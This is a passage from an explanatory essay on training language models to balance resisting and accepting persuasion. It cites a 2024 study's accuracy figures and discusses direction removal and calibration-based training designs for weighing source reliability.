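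Training a model only to resist wrong arguments can make it reject right ones too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on conversations in which another model argued for an answer. They trained some copies only to resist wrong arguments, some only to accept right ones, and some on equal numbers of both. Llama-3.1-70B originally adopted misinformation in 60.8% of cases. This fell to 15.1% with resist-only training and 22.7% with balanced training, so resist-only training would have looked better on a test that contained only false claims. But in conversations where the other model was right half the time, the resist-only copies also rejected good corrections. Balanced training raised average accuracy on that mixture from 48.9% to 63.9% across three models.

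After the balanced training, models switched to a proposed answer when it seemed more likely than their own, and the speaker's apparent confidence made little difference. This is a good way to treat extraordinary claims, because their low prior should count for a lot. But the speakers were other language models without credentials, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn which sources are reliable enough to outweigh a low prior.

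Removing a direction can't teach that either, because the formula subtracts the same signal whether the speaker inspected the dam or heard about it secondhand. A developer could set α higher for unreliable sources, but the system would then need another way to identify them. Removal is more useful for finding out what a model is responding to, or as a stopgap where false endorsements are common.

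The four training methods can reward a model for treating good and bad sources differently, as long as the examples include both. Designers should probably start with paired examples, because these can separate rank from access directly and an ideal reasoner could calculate their targets. Designers could then use a calibration reward on real questions with known answers to check their assumptions about how reliable people are. The final test should use officials' claims that were not in the training data, including some that sounded absurd but turned out to be true.
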